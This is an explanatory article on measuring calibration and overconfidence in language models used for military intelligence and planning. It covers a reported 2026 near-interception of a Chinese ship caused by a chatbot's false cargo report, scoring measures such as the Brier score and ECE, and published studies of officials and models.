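# Calibration and overconfidence of language models in military planning and intelligence

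## Calibration, overconfidence and the military uses of language models

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that has been trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents. It is calibrated when the things it calls 80 percent likely turn out true about 80 percent of the time, and overconfident when they turn out true less often. Psychologists and meteorologists measured calibration and overconfidence in people long before anyone measured them in software. Both matter in military planning and intelligence because commanders often have to act on a judgment before anyone can check it, and how sure the judgment sounds affects what they do.

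### The report on the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, according to CNN, a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese vessel. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Forces were already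 preparing to intercept the ship when officials re-examined the intelligence, found the error and halted the operation.

This account rests on unnamed sources. According to the passage quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), CNN had four sources for the plan to intercept the ship, but only two for the armed boarding party and two for the aircraft in the air. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. It is also unclear which model made the mistake. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that the chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government system. Retellings also differ on who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* (2026) credits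 an analyst, while the passage in Raw Story credits officials who reviewed the analyst's work.

Three senators have since asked for inspector general investigations of this case and of a strike in Minab, Iran, which public reports blame on outdated geographical data in a targeting platform. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. If the reports are right, stale data caused the Minab error and a false identification caused the other. A calibration test would count both as misses, because its score depends only on the stated probability and the outcome.

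The accounts by Schuler and Raw Story quote neither a probability nor a confidence rating from the ship report. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, and ynet adds that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. These accounts don't show whether the chatbot hedged its identification and the hedge was lost in the rewriting, which would be a drafting fault, or whether it answered without hedging, which might be a calibration fault. Only a record of both the chatbot's answer and the rewriting could settle this.

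### Where the models are at work in late 2026

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reported 1.5 million users in June. Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, reported more than 1.7 million by early September, when the department had just added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. The department intends planning to be one of the portal's uses, but the counts of unique users don't show how many of them draft assessments or plans. The two new tools are accredited for controlled unclassified information, so work on secret intelligence has to be done on other systems.

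One such place is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that on the first day of the Iran war, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to produce and rank about 1,000 targets. In March, Desmarais (2026) reported in *AI on the battlefield* that the Pentagon had cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had turned to OpenAI. On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of vendors authorized to provide frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. By June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, were describing the White House as "slapped down" for trying to ban Anthropic's products. It is unclear whether Claude still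 runs inside Maven in December 2026.

A tester therefore has to find out which model and version a tool uses on the day of the test, and should expect this to change. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon's January AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and a calibration result for one version may not hold for the next.

In practice, little separates querying data from intelligence analysis. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, told a conference in November that automated analysis "doesn't exist today", although AI speeds up research and the querying of data (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). But in the ship case, according to CNN, the analyst was querying data and got back an analytic judgment.

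Such judgments appear in several kinds of military document. An intelligence assessment is a judgment about what is true or what will happen, such as what a ship is carrying. A warning is an assessment that something harmful may be coming, sent early enough for someone to act. Planning staffs write courses of action, which are the candidate plans they compare for a commander. Each staff section also keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated view of the situation and what it means for the current plan. Assessments and warnings often include a probability or a word that stands for one. Courses of action and running estimates usually don't, but they contain many claims that can turn out wrong, such as that a bridge will bear the traffic or that the enemy's reserve is two days away.

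### Stated confidence, implied confidence and token probability

When a model answers a question about the ship's cargo, its stated confidence is the probability or probability word it writes in the answer, such as "85 percent" or "very likely". Intelligence doctrine ties some probability words to ranges of numbers, so a tester can score those too.

Implied confidence is the certainty a reader takes from wording, omissions and ranking where the text gives no probability. If the model writes only that the vessel is carrying centrifuge parts, a reader still comes away with some degree of certainty. Kane and Chaudhry describe this risk when they warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and prioritized targets may lead operators to defer too much. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar concern about nuclear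 decisions, where AI may create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' view of events. Neither piece measures the effect. To measure it, a tester needs readers, or some stand-in for them, because the certainty depends on how they interpret the text.

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Some interfaces reveal these probabilities. If the tester asks whether the ship carries nuclear components and allows only "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" can serve as a confidence figure. Token probability is a much weaker guide to confidence in free text, because a high probability for "nuclear" after "components of a" mainly shows that the word fits the sentence. The same claim can also be worded in many ways, which splits the probability among them.

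These figures can differ within one exchange. A model might assign "yes" a probability of 0.7, write "95 percent" when someone asks how sure it is, and then draft a paragraph with no qualifier. Well-calibrated token probabilities would be of little help to a commander who sees only the paragraph, so a test result can't be interpreted without knowing which kind of confidence the tester measured.

### The measures

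Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person or model assigns to statements match how often those statements turn out true. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds the share of judgments that were correct. Published tests have found it in both people and models. On a yes-or-no question, confidence is the probability assigned to the favoured answer, so a model that gives an attack a 10 percent chance is 90 percent confident that no attack will come.

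Resolution is how well a judge's probabilities separate statements that turn out true from those that turn out false. A calibrated judge can still have no resolution. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

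$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of judgments, $p_i$ is the probability given to statement $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the statement turned out true and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, covers calibration only. The tester sorts the judgments into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

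$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

$B$ is the number of groups, $n_b$ is the number of judgments in group $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are that group's accuracy and average confidence.

A model that assigns a probability of 90 percent to each of ten statements, six of which turn out to be true, is overconfident by 90 minus 60, or 30 percentage points. Each true statement adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum and each false one adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. The six true and four false statements add up to 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.33, where lower is better. If the model had assigned 60 percent each time, it would have scored 0.24. Assigning 50 percent to every statement always gives 0.25, so the model's 90 percent judgments scored worse on these ten statements than even odds would have.

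| What the model says about the ten statements | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent for each | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 50 percent for each | none | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 60 percent for each | none | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80 percent for five (four true), 40 percent for five (two true) | none | 0 | 0.20 |

A little algebra explains the first three scores. If a share $q$ of the statements is true and the model gives every one of them the probability $p$, then

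$$\text{Brier} = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

When $q$ is 0.6, the last term is 0.24 whatever the value of $p$. The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. It is 0.09 for a forecast of 90 percent, 0.01 for 50 percent and zero for 60 percent. The Brier score therefore rewards honesty, because a model's expected score, calculated from the probability it actually holds, is best when it reports that probability.

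The model in the last row of the table scores below 0.24 because of its resolution. It is calibrated in both groups and also sorts the statements into a more likely and a less likely set, which lowers the score by another 0.04. ECE does not reflect this improvement, because it is zero both for this model and for one that assigns 60 percent to every statement. A vendor who quotes only a low ECE may be describing a model that gives every statement the same average probability.

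The overall overconfidence figure can also hide miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model is right on seven of ten judgments at 90 percent confidence and on eight of ten at 60 percent. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 75 percent, so its overconfidence is zero, but each group is off by 20 points and the ECE is 0.20. ECE, by contrast, can show miscalibration where there is none if the sample is small. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten independent statements a probability of 60 percent each, exactly six will come true only about a quarter of the time, and in every other case the measured ECE will be above zero.

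### Single outcomes, and accuracy without calibration

Suppose the chatbot had put the chance of nuclear components at 90 percent. Its error would not prove that figure wrong, since a calibrated judge who says 90 percent is mistaken one time in ten. A single case can disprove only a claim of certainty. The error would still be weak evidence of overconfidence, because it is four times as likely from a model whose 90 percent judgments are right 60 percent of the time as from a calibrated one, and a tester may reasonably grow more suspicious. Ten judgments can provide much stronger evidence if they are independent, because a calibrated model that gave each a 90 percent chance would get six or fewer right only about 1.3 percent of the time. Ten statements about the same ship would not be independent, as they would mostly be right or wrong together.

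Incidents also reach the press because something went wrong. Nobody has published how many cargoes the same chatbot identified correctly that spring, so we can't calculate the share it got right and compare that with any stated probability. The senators asked investigators to look for other significant failures that had not been disclosed. A full list would be useful, but it would still omit the successes, so it could not show whether the models were well calibrated.

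Accuracy is also distinct from calibration. A model that is right on 95 of 100 questions while saying 60 percent each time is very accurate but badly underconfident. Its Brier score is 0.17, slightly worse than the 0.16 of a model that is right on only 80 and says 80 percent each time. A model that is right on 90 of 100 and claims certainty on all of them is more dangerous for a commander, because nothing in its answers marks the ten that need checking. Yet its Brier score is 0.10, only slightly worse than the 0.09 of an equally accurate model that says 90 percent each time. The problem is clear from its overconfidence of ten percentage points, which is a good reason to report the measures side by side.

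Much of the public argument about military AI is about accuracy. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark from April 2025, on which frontier models gave invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual queries. Those models are now old, and assessing their calibration would also require a record of how confident they were in the invented answers. The senators want standards ensuring that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No analyst, human or machine, meets that standard on hard questions. But a fallible analyst can still be calibrated, and a commander who knows that a judgment has a 60 percent chance of being right can have someone check the manifest before sending a boarding party.

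## What published measurements lead a tester to expect

Staffs and agencies already act on human judgment, so a tester who finds a model overconfident will want to compare it with the officers and analysts who would use it. The two largest studies of such people found opposite biases.

### Officials and analysts

National security officials are badly overconfident when they answer quickly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports 63,130 probability judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges, which draw students from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials rated 90 percent likely were true 57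 percent of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

Their errors also leaned towards false positives, as they believed false statements too readily. Statements they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time, an error of 22 points, while statements they rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, an error of 33 points. The wording of the questions could have produced this lean by chance, so Friedman gave some participants a question and others its reverse, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up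 to 100 percent, but across 280 questions their sum averaged 110 percent and exceeded 100 for 244 of them.

A randomly chosen group of officials received two minutes of training, in which they read that earlier participants had been overconfident and would have scored better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of officials who did not receive the training. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution, so the training changed how much certainty officials expressed more than it changed their ability to tell true statements from false ones. Each official took only one survey, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts.

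In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence products that 15 Canadian government analysts had written about the Middle East and Africa over about six years. In 94 percent of the forecasts, the analysts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 percent. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always giving the base rate. The forecasts were well calibrated, but underconfident by 7.6 points on average.

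Review is the most likely reason for the difference. Friedman says the survey measured intuition, which is only the first step in an analysis. In the Canadian unit, an analyst drafted each forecast, a manager reviewed it, and colleagues and other officials usually commented. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must defend their forecasts to sceptical readers become cautious. They also found more underconfidence on the forecasts that mattered most to policy.

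But the studies differ in other ways. Friedman chose the statements, while the analysts wrote their own forecasts and could presumably avoid questions they had little to say about. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, although including them with partial credit raised the Brier score only to 0.090. Neither study used the same questions in both a quick survey and a full review. Friedman also summarizes smaller studies of US intelligence. One found early overconfidence about nuclear proliferation that later decreased, and another found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

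A fair comparison therefore sets a model's unreviewed answer against an official's quick answer. If analysts drafted a report with a model and then reviewed it, the fair comparison is with other reviewed reports.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Models are also overconfident on average, but this depends heavily on the questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on questions including trivia, science, logic and reading comprehension. The models' average confidence was 88 percent, and their accuracy was 79 percent. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists call the hard-easy effect and have known in people since the 1970s.

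GPT-4o was more confident on logic problems it mostly got wrong than on reading questions it mostly got right. On 86 logic problems from the US law school admission test, it was right 36 percent of the time and its confidence was 86 percent. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, it was right 93 percent of the time and its confidence was 79 percent.

Those two tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. They give the model a person's sex and a minimum age, and it guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US actuarial tables supply the actual chance. For guesses within one year, the models' stated chance averaged 34.2 percent, and the actual chance was 9.6 percent. For guesses within 20 years, the stated chance averaged 80.5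 percent, and the actual chance was 92.0 percent.

The models did notice that the task had become easier, but they adjusted too little. The actual chance rose by 82 points and stated confidence by only 46, or about 0.56 points for each point of accuracy. If $a$ is the actual percentage and $c$ the stated one, a straight line through the two results is

$$c = 34.2 + 0.56\,(a - 9.6).$$

Confidence and accuracy are equal at about 66 percent. On this line, the models are overconfident on harder questions, where accuracy is below that level, and underconfident on easier ones. The crossing point will differ for other models and tests, but any model whose confidence changes less than its accuracy will show the same pattern.

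Michael and colleagues' explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. This can mislead testers who label a question "hard" because the model got it wrong. They will find overconfidence on the hard questions even in a perfectly calibrated model, because accuracy on them is zero by construction. LifeEval avoids this problem because it sets difficulty from actuarial tables. Intelligence questions have no such tables, so experts should rate their difficulty before anyone compares the model's answers with the outcomes.

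Models are also overconfident when they give ranges, which matters because many military estimates are quantities, such as the number of missiles an enemy has left. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for intervals that would contain the right answer with a given probability. The 500 test questions asked for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The 99 percent intervals contained the answer only about 65 percent of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer 63 percent of the time when the target was 90 percent, and 64 percent of the time when it was 99 percent.

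Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it drew on only part of the range of possible answers and missed the extremes. That would explain why coverage stops rising, but they assume this mechanism and do not test it directly. Their main results come from three small, cheap models that are now old, so a tester should not expect 65 percent from a current one. The test is still worth repeating, because a model may do well on yes-or-no questions and still give ranges that are far too narrow.

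### The dispute over reasoning models

Published results conflict on whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are better calibrated than other models. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six others. But Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. Nel tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. All the questions were settled after 1 October 2025, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. Accuracy ranged only from 64 to 69 percent, but ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 on a very high reasoning setting.

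Much of that spread probably comes from how the models interpreted the prompt, which asked for the chance, from 0 to 100, that the outcome would be "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, yet gave a figure of 50 or more on 299 of the 300 questions. It was probably stating confidence in its own answer. If so, the scoring treated a "no" with 95 percent confidence as a 95 percent chance of "yes", and penalized correct "no" answers more heavily the more confident they were. Nel's other figures fit this explanation. Only 34 percent of the events to which GPT-5.2 gave 90 or more happened, but about 72 percent of its answers at that level of confidence were correct.

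| Model | "No" answers | Figures in the lower half of the scale | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 (very high reasoning) | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |

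Only Claude gave roughly as many low figures as "no" answers, so its low ECE may partly reflect that it followed the instruction. The last column largely avoids this problem by comparing accuracy with the model's confidence in whichever answer it favoured. On this measure, all five models are still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst. The last three models in the table, which Nel describes as reasoning models, remain more overconfident than the other two. Reasoning may not be the cause, though, because there are only five models and each comes from a different developer.

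The LifeEval result also has a weakness, because three of its five reasoning models may have remembered the right probabilities instead of judging their own uncertainty. Those three clearly used values from the actuarial tables in 50 to 72 percent of their answers. Memory can't explain the reasoning models' whole advantage over the chat models, though, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never showed clear signs of using the tables and still had lower ECEs (0.040 and 0.063) than any chat model.

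The advantage was much less consistent on Michael and colleagues' other tests. In one, they showed Claude Sonnet 4 a set of answers as if it had written them. About half were false, but its average confidence in them was 96 percent, and it was the worst calibrated of the eleven models on that test. The kind of task may therefore matter. Reasoning can help a model work out a life expectancy, but it cannot supply missing information about next month's events, and Nel suggests, without having tested it, that reasoning may only add arguments for the model's first guess.

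*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison because it changes only the amount of reasoning within one model. It tested GPT-5 on 200 multiple-choice questions at low, standard and high reasoning effort, with Brier scores of 0.141, 0.117 and 0.121 respectively. The standard and high scores are too close to tell apart, given how much the scores varied between runs. More reasoning did no visible harm here, but a tester should still run the model at the setting the military tool uses, since the label "reasoning model" is little help by itself in predicting calibration.

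### Models released in 2026

Newer models have replaced nearly all of those in the studies above. ConfidenceBench covers some of the models from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question, though a single volunteer is a weak baseline. Claude's Opus models improved from 0.191 for Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and then to 0.103, although some of that gain came from greater accuracy. Recent models can still be poorly calibrated. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of all fifteen models, 0.367, and an ECE of 0.344.

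The best models in that study were somewhat underconfident on questions that seem impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They assigned 25 percent confidence to their answers, which is the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right more often than that. So models can identify some hard questions. Questions that only look answerable may be more dangerous, and whether a ship is carrying nuclear components could easily be one of them.

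*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on work closer to a staff officer's. The models searched a folder of invented finance and insurance documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. Five of the six also took an easy quiz on reading charts. The table shows average stated confidence and the percentage of correct answers for two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.

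| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: stated | GPT-5.6 Sol: correct | Fable 5: stated | Fable 5: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chart quiz | 98 | 97 | 89 | 97 |
| Relevant documents only | 98 | 83 | 92 | 89 |
| Relevant documents among others | 98 | 79 | 88 | 81 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence matched its accuracy on the quiz only because the quiz was easy. On a harder task, its accuracy fell by 18 points while its confidence stayed at about 98 percent. Fable 5 was underconfident by 8 points on the quiz but overconfident by about 8 points when it had to search through irrelevant documents. The hard-easy effect therefore persists in 2026 models, though its size varies a great deal between them.

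These gaps are probably somewhat too large. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because they gave a date or an amount in an unexpected format. There were also only 41 questions, and the chart quiz used images instead of documents, so it differed in more than difficulty. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, names defence staff work as the next setting to test but has not published results for it.

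A model that is well calibrated on one task may not be on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score in ConfidenceBench, but on Sánchez's chart quiz its confidence was 98 percent and its accuracy was 84 percent.

Developers' own documents are of little help. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None gave a calibration result, although OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had done so in 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call their review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, lists only one evaluation, and OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists the same one.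 That evaluation covers cases that users flagged, which, like the incidents in the news, leave out most of the successes.

None of the independent studies above tested GPT-6 Astra. Testers will often find this gap, because a model may enter military use before anyone outside the developer has measured its calibration. A defence buyer will therefore usually have to measure it or ask the vendor to do so.

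### What carries over to defence tasks

None of these model studies used classified reporting, real warnings or military plans, and KalshiBench was mostly about sport, politics, entertainment and business, so their specific figures should not be applied to military work. It would be a mistake, for example, to subtract nine points from every probability a military chatbot gives because Michael and colleagues found nine points of overconfidence on average. A tester can still reasonably expect overconfidence on hard questions, large differences between models, and confidence that changes too little with difficulty.

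It is less safe to assume that models share the officials' lean towards false positives. All five models in KalshiBench predicted "yes" too rarely, between 69 and 109 times when about 120 of the events happened. In a warning system, that lean would be more dangerous than the officials', because a wrong "no" can mean a missed attack. Nel did not also ask the questions in reverse, so some of the lean may come from how they were worded. Friedman's check, asking each question both ways and adding up the two probabilities, would show whether a given model leans either way.

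The hard-easy effect is the finding that matters most for defence, because a test and an operation may contain very different mixes of questions. Suppose a model is 85 percent confident in every answer, and is right on 95 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones. If four fifths of the test questions are easy, it will get 88 percent right and look slightly underconfident. If four fifths of the questions in a crisis are hard, the same model will get 67 percent right and be 18 points overconfident. Someone who trusted the test might have raised the model's probabilities before the crisis, which would make the overconfidence worse.

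Such a shift is likely in practice. Questions with clear answers rarely need a commander's attention, and an adversary works to make the important ones hard. But test questions need verifiable answers, which are often easier to find. A tester should therefore report calibration separately for each level of difficulty and include enough hard questions to measure calibration on them.

The effect also complicates comparisons with people. Friedman's officials were 33 points too confident in the statements they rated 90 percent likely, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 16 points overconfident when its folder held only the relevant documents. These figures don't show that the model is better calibrated than the officials, because the questions differed, possibly greatly in difficulty. A fair comparison requires giving both the same questions and the same information. The effect is not inevitable, since the Canadian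 analysts showed the reverse and were more underconfident on their harder forecasts than on their easier ones. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to professional caution, so it is worth testing whether similar review has the same effect on reports that analysts draft with a model.

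## Writing questions that can be scored

To compare a model with the officers and analysts who would use it, a tester needs questions whose answers nobody can dispute afterwards. Intelligence judgments are rarely worded clearly enough to be scored that way. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Such disagreements can last for years when nobody has said which events would settle them.

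Forecasting tournaments require people to state their judgments in advance. In 2010 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE), in which teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining probability judgments about world events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which trained its forecasters, grouped them into teams and adjusted their combined forecasts. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project was more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information, although one of its two sources for this is the company that grew out of the project.

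One of the project's questions was "Will Serbia be officially granted EU candidacy by 31 December 2011?" Martin's data contain 694,442 forecasts on 303 yes-or-no questions like this one. The number of questions matters more for a calibration test than the number of forecasts, because each question has only one outcome.

### The parts of a question

The event has to be something that either happens or doesn't. EU candidacy is a formal act with a date, whereas people could argue for years about whether Serbia had "moved closer to Europe". Words such as "could" and "likely" in a question leave the tester without an outcome to score, because almost anything could happen and whether something is likely is itself a judgment.

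A question about something that can happen to different degrees needs a threshold. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a test of forecasting models, gives the example of whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent. The threshold should leave the answer in doubt, because questions with obvious answers test a model only on probabilities near 0 or 100 percent.

Serbia became an EU candidate on 1 March 2012, two months after the question's deadline, so the answer was "no". A forecaster who had said 90 percent was wrong, despite being right about the trend, but could have claimed success if the question had no deadline.

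The question should also name the source that will settle it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026 and took the answer, $4.103 a gallon, from the US Energy Information Administration. Sources revise their figures, so the question should specify which version counts.

Some outcomes will be ambiguous anyway. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for bots. Annulment is reasonable, but whoever decides should not see the model's forecasts first, because they may then be more inclined to judge its worst misses ambiguous.

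The model also needs to read the question's criteria and fine print, which Metaculus includes in its standard prompt. People who built bots for the tournament reported that misread criteria and edge cases had caused catastrophic misses. A model may look overconfident when it has actually misread the question. Letting a model write the questions is also risky. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes trial runs in which AI systems assumed data that did not exist and wrote ambiguous criteria.

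### Rewriting a vague question

"Could Iran attempt to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz?" is one of the questions that Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, put to language models about the first days of the 2026 war. It is a natural question for a commander to ask, but hard to score. A tester could have rewritten it like this:

| Part | Original | Scorable version |
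|---|---|---|
| Event | "attempt to disrupt shipping" | A missile, drone, mine or gunfire hits a merchant ship in the strait or within 50 nautical miles of it |
| Threshold | none | At least three ships |
| Deadline | none | From 00:00 UTC on 1 March to 24:00 UTC on 31 March 2026 |
| Source | none | Incident reports that UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British naval office, publishes by 7 April |
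| Ambiguous outcomes | none | Hits count whoever fired; boardings do not; the question is void if the office stops publishing |

The rewritten question no longer mentions Iran because an incident report may describe a hit without naming the attacker. Keeping Iran would require a second source that assigns responsibility, and governments might disagree about that for months.

The three-ship question is also narrower than what the commander wanted to know. A response from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study, described how insurers could close the strait in practice by cancelling cover, without any physical closure. The three-ship question would miss this, but a second question about whether daily transits will fall below half of February's average would catch it. A vague judgment usually needs several scorable questions, and the tester should report the results together so that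 nobody can pick the flattering one afterwards.

### Forecasting a war in progress

Li and colleagues chose this war because it began after their models' training ended. If a model's training data included a war's outcome, a test of its forecasts would partly be a test of memory. This problem, called answer leakage, usually makes models look more accurate than they are.

The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, such as the first strikes and Qatar's halt to gas production. At each one, they gave five models a large file of news articles published up to then and asked three to five questions, 42 in all, requesting a probability for each. An event counted as having happened if it occurred before they finished writing the paper, at least a week later. They stress that a "no" may therefore only mean "not yet". A model that expected more countries to join the war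 would have scored badly if they joined a month too late to be counted.

One model answer suggests that later news is hard to keep out of a test. In their discussion of 28 February, Li and colleagues quote Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which their own timeline dates to 3 March. They may have put the quotation in the wrong place, or editors may have added text to a news page after it was first published. Saving each article when it appears would prevent the second problem.

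The models' average score was 0.72 out of 1. They did better on economic effects (0.79) than on political signalling (0.67). Li and colleagues call this score "calibration consistency", but it does not measure calibration. It is one minus the average distance between the probability and the outcome. If an event has a true chance $q$ and a model says $p$, the expected score is

$$1 - \bigl[q(1-p) + (1-q)p\bigr] = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,p.$$

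When $q$ is above one half, the average score keeps rising until $p$ reaches 1. For an event with a 70 percent chance, an honest estimate of 70 percent scores 0.58 on average, while a claim of certainty scores 0.70. The measure therefore rewards overconfidence, which Li and colleagues partly acknowledge when they warn that assertive estimates can inflate the scores. They archived the models' answers, so a tester could rescore them with the Brier score. Even then, the evidence would be weak because the 42 questions are related and all concern one war.

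### ForecastBench

ForecastBench prevents answer leakage by using only questions about future events. Excluding events before a model's training cutoff is less reliable, because published cutoffs are estimates and later rounds of training can add newer facts. In the original design, Karger and colleagues released 1,000 new questions every two weeks and gave the teams running models 24 hours to answer.

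Half the questions come from datasets. Software generates them by filling a template with figures from sources such as ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest, and they cover dates from a week to ten years ahead. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which advises the US government. RAND supplied only 18 of the 2,060 market questions in the original collection, while ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 4,375 dataset questions, so the conflict questions are mostly about counts of events.

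Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores the forecast by its distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. This is a sensible stopgap for a ranking, but a calibration test has to leave out unresolved questions because agreement with the crowd doesn't show that a forecast is right.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the best of the three, a test of equal accuracy gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The test found no clear difference, but it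 did not show that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate.

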